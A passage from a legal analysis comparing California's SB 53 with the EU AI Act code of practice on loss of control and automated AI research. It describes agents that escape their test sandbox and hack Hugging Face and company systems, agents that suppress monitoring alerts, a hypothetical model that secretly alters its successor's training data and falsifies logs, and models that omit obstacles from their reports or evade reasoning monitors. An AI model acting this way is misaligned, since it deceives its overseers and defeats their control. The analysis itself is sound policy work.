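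The AI Office could reduce this difference between companies without rewriting the code. When signatories compile their lists of risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel of independent experts, and international initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. If the office warned that automated research was outpacing safety testing across the industry, every signatory would have to consider the warning. A company that still left the risk off its list would have to describe in its report to the office how it identified risks.

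## Loss of control and evading control

Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the code has to assess. The code defines it as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The closest equivalent in SB 53 is the last item on its list of conduct, a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Despite the similar wording, SB 53 describes something a model does rather than a condition that people are in, as the code does.

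Loss of control and evasion of control can each happen without the other. In automated research, a company's agents might break out of the computers that confine them, which would be evasion even if the company could still direct them. The company might also lose control of agents that follow every instruction but work too fast for anyone to check the results.

### What each concept requires

Under SB 53, a model's evasion of control is a catastrophic risk only if the developer can foresee that sort of evasion leading to a single incident that meets the statute's casualty or property threshold. A model that copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month while its developer looked for it would have evaded control, but without that foreseeable harm there would be no catastrophic risk under the statute. The word "user" broadens the concept of evasion, because an agent that carries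 on after a customer tells it to stop has evaded the user's control even if the developer could still shut it down.

The code sets no minimum harm. A signatory does not have to identify a particular attack or accident before adding loss of control to its list.

Because the code's definition joins the three abilities with "or", a company might argue that it has not lost control while it can still switch the model off, even if it can no longer steer it. The better reading is that losing any one of the three abilities is enough to count as loss of control. Signatories are to interpret the code according to its purpose, and a model that people can stop but not correct is not under control in any useful sense.

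The definition also lists what the risk may emerge from, including deception, self-improvement and a model "autonomously creating or improving" AI models or systems. The drafts had longer passages on AI research under this heading, but only this phrase remains. The code does not define "autonomously". A model that chose its own research questions and trained its own successor would surely qualify, but the test case is less clear because people might still set the priorities. This ambiguity makes little difference, because the phrase describes only a possible cause of a risk that the signatory has to assess anyway.

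### Which incidents a developer must report in California

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature defined four kinds, and the harm they require varies a great deal. (A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training.)

| Critical safety incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
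| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Presumably more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property loss |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, one injured person is enough. For incidents in which a catastrophic risk materialises, the statute does not specify how much harm must result. Presumably it must be mass harm, since a risk of mass harm has hardly materialised until mass harm occurs. A purely financial disaster could count, so an incident of this second kind does not strictly require an injury.

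The act uses "loss of control" without defining it. Since the legislature wrote "evading the control" elsewhere, "loss of control" may well cover more, including failures where the model did nothing to escape. If staff stopped checking an agent's work and a faulty machine then hurt somebody, a developer might have to report the injury.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report when there has been no harm at all. It has several conditions of its own:

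- The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the act does not define.
- It must use them against its developer, so lying to a customer does not count.
- Its purpose must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last condition depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls is arguably evading control, which meets the conduct part of that definition. But the definition also requires a prospect of mass harm, which the deception alone does not establish. A weak model could therefore lie to its monitors every day without creating a reportable incident, even though a single lie by a model with expert hacking skills might be reportable.

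The statute gives no figure for how large the increase in risk must be. If the deception shows that the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the risk is ten times what the developer believed, but still small. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can say that the deception revealed a fault in the model, not a greater risk of catastrophe.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, so the legislature clearly expected some reports about models used inside a company.

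### Serious incidents and near misses in Europe

The code's list of serious incidents is broader, and it has a deadline for the first report on each kind:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

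The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company need only suspect that the model was reasonably likely to have caused the incident, directly or indirectly. A cyberattack that injures nobody and costs €100,000 could be reportable in Europe if the breach was serious, but probably not in California unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the state's act describes.

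However, deception is not on the European list. Suppose A gives its developer false reports about its own behaviour for three months, and the developer finds out before anything else happens. The deception might be a critical safety incident under SB 53 if A could carry out a mass-casualty attack, but under the code it is a serious incident only if it led to a breach or one of the listed harms.

It might still be a near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself. They must consider what they know of near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss that suggests unacceptable risk is grounds for reviewing their safety framework early. If a related serious incident happens later, the report on it must include any pattern of near misses the company has detected.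 SB 53 has no equivalent term.

### Staff approve work they no longer understand

Suppose the company in the test case has ten reviewers, who together can properly check 200 changes to its training code a day. A starts submitting 800 a day. The reviewers approve all of them, giving each change a quarter of the time it needs, and after a few months nobody can explain how the code works. A has hidden nothing and answers every question honestly.

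This is not evasion under SB 53, because A has done nothing to get away from its developer. The lack of human oversight does not create a catastrophic risk under the statute either, because A has committed no cyberattack or listed crime. Nor is there a critical safety incident, because there has been no deception, and a loss of control over A would count only if it caused a death or injury. The developer would have to assess the situation only if it could foresee a qualifying catastrophe, for example because the unread code might produce a successor that attacks power stations.

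The code's definition requires the ability to direct a model *reliably*. The company can say that it still directs A, which does what it is asked, and that it can switch A off at any moment. But if the reviewers cannot tell whether A has followed an instruction, their control depends on A's good behaviour. Similarly, a manager who signs contracts in a language she cannot read is formally in charge but depends entirely on whoever wrote them.

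The code should therefore cover this case as a risk of losing control, even if a regulator could not prove that the company had already lost it. The code lists the level of human oversight and a lack of explainability as sources of risk, so the company would struggle to justify an assessment that ignored the 600 extra changes a day. The company would not have to file an incident report. The speed-up matters here because the reviewers cannot keep up with it. If the company hired 30 more reviewers and they could follow the work, the same pace of research would not amount to a loss of control.

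### A model quietly alters the training of its successor

Suppose A prepares the training data for B. A adds several thousand examples that teach B to overlook certain faults in A's work, and omits those examples from the log it gives to staff.

This clearly falls within the code's concept. The glossary's definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that undermines oversight, and the false log does both. A has also changed another model without permission. Staff can no longer modify B reliably, because it does not receive the training they think they are giving it. Once the company discovered this, it could not credibly keep calling the risk acceptable without a new assessment.

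It is less clear whether A has caused a serious incident. If A broke into a protected data store to add the examples, the company should probably treat this as a cybersecurity breach and, if it was serious, report it within five days. If A had permission to edit the data and misused that permission, the breach is harder to identify. The company might then have only a near miss, which it would keep in its own records.

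SB 53 covers this case better than the other two. A has evaded its developer's control in a real sense and has deceived the developer outside any evaluation. It has arguably also made an unauthorised modification to B's weights, because the training data determine what those weights become, but that kind of incident counts only if it causes an injury.

The deception is reportable if it subverts controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it does depends on what A taught B. If B can carry out major cyberattacks and will now hide faults from the people who rely on it to check A, there is a good argument that the developer must report. That argument would not apply if A had secretly taught B only to write shorter sentences. B does not need to be above the computing threshold, because A is the frontier model that deceived the developer.

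The 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and a model that is good at deception delays discovery. The company in the test case could be well into training B's successor by the time it reported the incident.

### Competition makes staff unwilling to stop

In the last case the staff understand the work and A deceives nobody. They would like to pause for three months to test B, and could do so by pressing a button. But a rival is only two months behind, so they carry on.

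If staff could stop automated AI research but continue because of competition, that is not evasion under SB 53. It is probably not a loss of control under the code either, because the staff still have the ability to stop. That ability may be worth little if competition deters everyone from using it, but the causes the code lists under loss of control are all traits or acts of models. If commercial pressure also counted, nearly every company in a competitive market would have lost control of its product.

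Other provisions may apply. A signatory of the code must act on any risk it finds unacceptable, even if a rival does not. In California, a large developer must comply with its own published framework, so it breaks the law if it does not pause when the framework says it will. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

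A company that is at first unwilling to do without A can become unable to do so over time. If it relies on A for two years and the researchers who could work without A leave, the remaining staff will still be able to switch A off, but may be unable to correct B without A's help. The code's definition would then begin to fit, but SB 53's would not, because A would still not have evaded anyone's control.

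### The events of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Agents running on these models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to the complaint by the Attorney General of California, hundreds of agents carried out the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face contacted it.

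Agents also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and ran commands on its research computers. The complaint alleges that they obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. This is arguably the more important of the two attacks for automated research, because a company builds and tests its next models on computers like these. An agent with enough access might be able to alter a successor's training.

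The agents evaded their developer's control in any ordinary sense. OpenAI also lost control under the code's definition, at least for a time, because it could not reliably direct agents when it did not know what they were doing. That definition does not require the loss to be permanent. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

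KQED concluded that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico for the same conclusion. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training and testing. Outsiders cannot easily know whether OpenAI also sent the state a confidential report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

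The conclusion is plausible, because no injury or billion-dollar loss has come to light, but KQED's summary of the law is incomplete. KQED says that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them, even if no one is injured. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive subversion of the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

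It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. An agent that forces its way out of a test environment has not necessarily deceived its developer. Any deception of Hugging Face does not count, because Hugging Face did not develop the models. If the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors, the deception condition would be met. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether a long, coordinated attack that it had failed to notice demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arguably it did, since the agents might attack a bank or a hospital network next time.

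A later disclosure comes closer to the statute's wording. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent suppressed an alert so that staff would believe nothing was wrong, it deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring in ordinary use. Only the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met. The ability alone would not be enough, because the act refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques.

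### What OpenAI reported in Europe

The attack on Hugging Face fits the code's list easily, because a cyberattack can be a serious cybersecurity breach without injuring anyone. OpenAI, which has signed the code, announced its models' involvement on 21 July, so its first report was due by 26 July at the latest. The attack on OpenAI's own computers probably counts too, since the code does not require the victim to be another company.

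*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a company that sells compliance training, reports that OpenAI filed a report with the Commission. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) takes the firmer view that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which the code added. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a hack with little lasting damage is not legally a serious incident, even if the code lists it as one. An incident involving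 only unreleased models would also raise the question of whether the Act covers such models at all.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI sent no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

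*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents, and that lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

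### Whether California's lawsuit relies on SB 53

California sued OpenAI on the same day. The caption of its complaint cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a statement of the suit's purpose, which does not mention SB 53 either. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair ones, so the state could try to use a breach of SB 53 as one example of an unlawful practice, but its case does not depend on such a breach.

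The older laws help the state because it does not have to show that anyone foresaw 50 casualties, or that an agent deceived OpenAI. It relies instead on allegations that OpenAI tested unsafely and made misleading statements about its safeguards. But the penalties are far below SB 53's maximum. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), and also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

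Four nonprofits also relied on the Unfair Competition Law when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither would be a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in the way the statute requires. The database intrusion might well be reportable under the European code.

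SB 53 could still apply to a failure of control if a company breaks its own commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group says it did not do so for its newest models. If the commitment is in OpenAI's framework and the group is right, OpenAI has broken the law even if no model escaped.

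California's complaint mentions the industry's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn that rapid acceleration could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state uses these points to argue that OpenAI needed better safeguards, and does not treat the acceleration as a wrong in itself. The state would have little basis to sue a company that made its research four times faster but told the truth about its safeguards and kept its agents contained.

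## Thresholds for automated research in developers' own safety frameworks

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act limits the pace of AI research, but some developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for how far models can automate it. A few developers published such thresholds before either law required a framework. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as replacing a junior researcher, and others on changes in the company's research, such as a doubling of its pace.

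A model can meet a threshold based on replacing researchers without meeting one based on the pace of research, and the reverse is also possible. A model that could replace any junior researcher might barely speed up research at a company that is short of chips. Another might double the pace by writing everyone's code, even if it couldn't replace anyone. A threshold based on pace also takes effect late, because nobody can measure a speed-up until it has begun.

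### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set its self-improvement thresholds in April 2025. Its first framework, from 2023, included self-improvement under the broader heading of model autonomy.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level means full automation of AI research. As a sign of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that does research better than human scientists or a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that such a step took in 2024, if that pace is sustained for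 several months.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that, in general, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. For self-improvement, it specifically requires tighter security at the High level. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

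OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's thresholds are far lower, at 50 people and $1 billion. But OpenAI can rate a model's research ability High without tracing it to a particular disaster. The company says it is concerned that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can recognise and respond to them.

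The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level would take effect too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. That estimate is about right if "several months" means seven, since seven months of research at five times the old pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. If it means three, the figure is 15 months. The critique also faults OpenAI for not specifying the number of months and for not giving a working definition of a generational improvement.

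The critique also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results. When OpenAI assessed its model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. The critique proposes halting development once an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This threshold would be easier to check, but task length is only a rough guide to how much a model speeds up a company's research, so the rule might halt development at a company whose research had not accelerated much.

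### The first release at the High level

OpenAI's recent system cards, the reports on safety testing that it publishes with new models, give some idea of how it applies these levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, describes five tests of self-improvement:

- finding and fixing 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days;
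- writing faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip;
- improving an existing model's performance in five hours, also on one chip;
- solving 72 machine-learning problems from public competitions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below what OpenAI calls its "indicative threshold" for the High level. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the small model's training, a task where the best human solution cuts training time by about 72%. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small setup does not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier.

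These tests measure particular skills, while the High level concerns the effect on a whole research staff. A debugging score can't be converted into a number of assistants, so the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI had outside organisations test Astra's biological and hacking abilities, but the card lists no outside evaluation of self-improvement, so the critique's point about GPT-5.5 still applied in September.

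Eleven weeks later, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI describes Astra as the first such model it is deploying "externally", so an unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High level from others it ran for information.

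OpenAI released the models despite the rating. It says it applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened its internal security against both human misuse and misaligned behaviour by the models. The new card includes an analysis of how self-improvement could lead to harm, whereas the September card had one only for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the High level, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most. Two other findings in the card support that doubt. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A company that relies on a model for research needs accurate reports from it, particularly if staff have less time to check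 each one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, describes sandboxing models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them internally. These measures can prevent a model from doing damage while it works, but they do not ensure that safety testing keeps up with the research.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. In November it was still rating models High and Critical. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, places the company's planned automated researcher under the first of its three main goals, together with keeping people in the self-improvement loop.

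### Anthropic's policy and its compliance document

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has used both kinds of measure. From October 2024, it had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such a model required stronger security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A higher threshold concerned a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

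According to the online critique of OpenAI's red line, Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, compared with OpenAI's fivefold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, also includes a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which Delaney and colleagues cite as an example of a company treating sabotage by its own models as a threat. A model that does most of a company's research has many such opportunities, because it works on the code and data that produce its successor.

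SB 53 led Anthropic to publish a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) names cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control among the dangers the framework covers. It does not name automated AI research, but these dangers are only examples, so the framework may still cover it.

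When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025, it said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond what regulation required. This explains why a capability could appear in only one of the two documents, but it does not show that automated research falls outside SB 53.

A company also has a practical reason to keep a research threshold out of its compliance document. SB 53 binds large developers to their published frameworks, so a promise in that document to stop using a model for research until testers had finished with it would have legal consequences that it might not have in a voluntary policy. Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

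### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reached the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind recommended a level of security against theft for each threshold, with the stricter level for full automation.

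It also had a provision, which Delaney and colleagues quote, for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which there was a significant risk of such a model undermining human control.

Unlike some other developers, Meta and xAI set no separate threshold for automated research in their 2025 frameworks. Meta's February framework set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's August framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Both documents predate SB 53, so they show what the companies chose to do voluntarily, but they don't show how either now interprets the law.

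### How the test case would fare

The company in the test case has a fourfold speed-up, and model A does most of its research. The table shows how the thresholds apply to the company, assuming its pace before the speed-up was typical of 2024.

| Threshold | Would acceleration alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: equivalent to a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Very probably |
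| OpenAI, Critical: a superhuman research agent, or generational progress in a fifth of the time | Not on pace alone |
| Anthropic, from October 2024: full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work | Probably |
| Anthropic, as the online critique gives it: a twofold acceleration | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0: progress substantially faster than the historical rate | Very probably |
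| Google DeepMind, version 3.0: full automation of any AI research team at comparable cost | Not necessarily, because people may still do part of the work |

The result for OpenAI's Critical level depends on the starting point. If the company was already progressing 25% faster than in 2024, a fourfold speed-up would bring it to five times the 2024 pace. Six months at that pace would probably count as "several months".

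The same facts would therefore meet most of the companies' thresholds but not the definition of catastrophic or systemic risk. This is possible because a company can set a threshold for a capability before anyone has established what harm the capability will lead to.

None of the three companies with research thresholds treats the acceleration of research as a harm in itself. In OpenAI's explanation, acceleration is a warning sign that capabilities and risks might develop faster than the company can oversee them. Anthropic's earlier threshold was both a warning sign, because it required an argument about misaligned goals, and a reason for tighter security. In Google DeepMind's framework, the main response was security, although the provisions on internal use also address loss of control.

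Tighter security makes sense as a response to fast research if the worry is that somebody will steal the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that a stolen copy could help adversaries automate their own AI research without the developer's safeguards. A thief who took model A might get the fourfold speed-up without having to develop the model. But guarding A more closely would not reduce the company's own backlog of untested models.

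### What SB 53 lets a developer choose

Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires a large developer's framework to include thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but it does not list those capabilities. The word "could" is broad enough that a developer could easily justify including automated research if it thinks this ability could lead to a qualifying incident, but a developer that sees no such connection may leave it out.

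The word "capabilities" suits some research thresholds better than others. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher is clearly a capability of the model, whereas a doubling of the company's pace is a fact about the company and may have other causes, such as new chips. The developer could still use the speed-up as evidence of what its model can do, but it would need to separate the model's contribution from other causes.

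The bill gave developers this freedom by design. It requires them to explain only "whether and how" they assess risks, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Earlier amendments, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them, would have required developers to include their capability thresholds in transparency reports too, but would still have let them choose the thresholds.

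Company practice does not settle what SB 53 means. OpenAI set its self-improvement thresholds in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the act, so it could not have been interpreting the final definition. A company may track a capability because its researchers are worried about it or because it wants one policy for every country, and it may omit one on cautious legal advice. A court would start from the text of the act and would have little reason to defer to the companies it regulates.

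Industry practice could still affect a developer's duties indirectly. Under section 22757.12(a)(1), the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the other leading developers adopted a similar research threshold, a developer without one would have to explain its approach to that practice. There is little sign of consensus yet, since one company uses a fivefold threshold, another uses a twofold threshold, and some frameworks in 2025 had none.

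The same development would have a greater effect in Europe. Signatories of the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If research thresholds became widely used, a signatory would find it harder to defend a framework without one, even though the code lists automated research only as a source of risk.

### Templates for reporting on internal use

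Companies that want to report more than the minimum about automated research could draw on two templates. Delaney and colleagues wrote one to satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code with a single report. It covers the means, motive and opportunity for two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an insider who misuses or steals a model.

Research ability is one of the means available to a misbehaving model. A company would report the model's results on tests of AI research and software engineering, along with figures for how much it contributes to real research. OpenAI's count of agent workdays is roughly such a figure.

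The template thus treats research ability as evidence of the damage a model could do. The main harms it identifies are sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model, but not acceleration. Delaney and colleagues also want governments and the public to have detailed information on how far companies have automated their research, as an early indicator of faster progress in AI. That purpose would justify reporting a fourfold speed-up even if the company had found no misbehaviour.

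They recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the test case, successor model B would therefore need its own report as soon as staff began using it, even if the company never sold it. They consider the material on misbehaving models, which includes the research figures, more suitable for a public summary than the material on insiders, which could help a thief. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies submit their summaries of internal risk to the state in confidence.

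METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers companies sample wording for a whole framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and says the example is neither state of the art nor a recommendation. Like the code, the August 2025 version lists automated AI research among the capabilities a company considers when it selects risks to assess beyond the four it always assesses. Automated research is not one of those four.

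The later version, from November 2025, adds a section on internal-use risk reports. Its timing provisions would also cover some automated research. The example company runs lighter tests before it gives a model new tools, extends access to new teams or uses the model "to run significant internal operations". Handing most of the company's research to model A would surely qualify. Before the research began, the company would therefore assess the model's current risk tier and determine which safeguards it needed.

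The company also tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional computing power. Tests therefore become more frequent as progress speeds up. If automated research shortened the doubling time from eight months to three, the tests would come every three months, and a company that needed four months for each round would soon find that it had too few testers.

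## Whether the law should name acceleration itself as a hazard

Some developers track how much their models speed up research without first working out whom the speed-up might hurt. A law could likewise require a company to test for acceleration, report it or limit it, even if nobody had connected it to a particular attack or accident.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since examined their statement and found some evidence that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but much less evidence about how dangerous that would be. It also pointed out that "pacing" could mean many policies. Writing acceleration into the law as a hazard is one of them.

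### Less time to find mistakes

The case for naming acceleration as a hazard starts from the premise that faster research leaves less time to detect and correct errors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of AI capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

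Suppose a flaw in one model's training data takes eight months to find. By then, a company that trains a new model every six months will have built one successor, while a company that trains one every six weeks will have built five. Each of those five may have inherited the flaw and helped to write the tests for the next.

IFP adds that acceleration could make dangers arrive much sooner than they otherwise would. This matters most where a new ability could help attackers before defenders have safeguards and countermeasures ready. In biology, for example, current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

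One objection to naming acceleration as a hazard is that speed also does good. Amodei accepts this, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A rule that delays a better model by a year may also delay some cures by a year. Automated research can also speed up safety work, as Anthropic's experiment with its own agents suggested.

IFP replies that slowing the automation of AI research need not slow innovation as a whole. Companies could move chips and staff to safety research, or to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This answers only part of the objection, because some cures may need a model that nobody has built yet, and patients would wait longer for them.

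The point about safety work is a bigger problem for the premise. If testing also becomes four times faster, a two-month test takes two weeks and fits into a six-week cycle. The danger comes from testing falling behind research, so a law that named speed alone would treat a company with no testing backlog the same as one months behind.

But a company can speed up only its own checks. Hospitals will not install software updates four times faster, or governments pass laws four times faster, just because an AI company does its checks four times faster. The premise is most convincing for dangers that people outside the company have to prepare for.

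### Whether the present rules act too late

The next premise is that a definition based on harm takes effect only when a dangerous model is close. Under SB 53, a developer has to assess its research only if it can foresee an incident of a listed kind. If the first signs of a dangerous ability appear halfway through a model's development, the company has three months' warning on a six-month cycle but only three weeks on a six-week cycle. On the shorter cycle, it may finish the model before its next quarterly summary to the state is due.

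Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that AI companies immediately start looking for signs that their models could greatly speed up AI progress. If they found such signs, they would pause development unless they had protective measures in place. Davidson described the proposal as a rough note and wrote it for companies' own policies rather than for legislators.

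*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, says legislators face an evidence dilemma. Acting too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence first. It also urges California to respond to recursive self-improvement, by which it means AI that fully automates AI research.

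One can argue against this premise that the existing rules on control and internal use are enough, perhaps with some repairs. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 took roughly this approach. One was the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill resembling SB 53 that was introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to IFP's summary, the bill would have required developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These provisions mention internal use but not AI research.

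OpenAI's request to California in August doesn't name AI research either. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents breaking into the company's own research computers. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that bypass internal security controls. In the test case the model stays within its permissions, so neither change would apply.

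The objection is fairly strong in Europe, where signatories of the code already have to consider automated research as a source of risk and forecast when their models will become more dangerous. It is weaker in California because, as IFP notes, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, so the evidence SB 53 is supposed to gather may not include the speed-up at all. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

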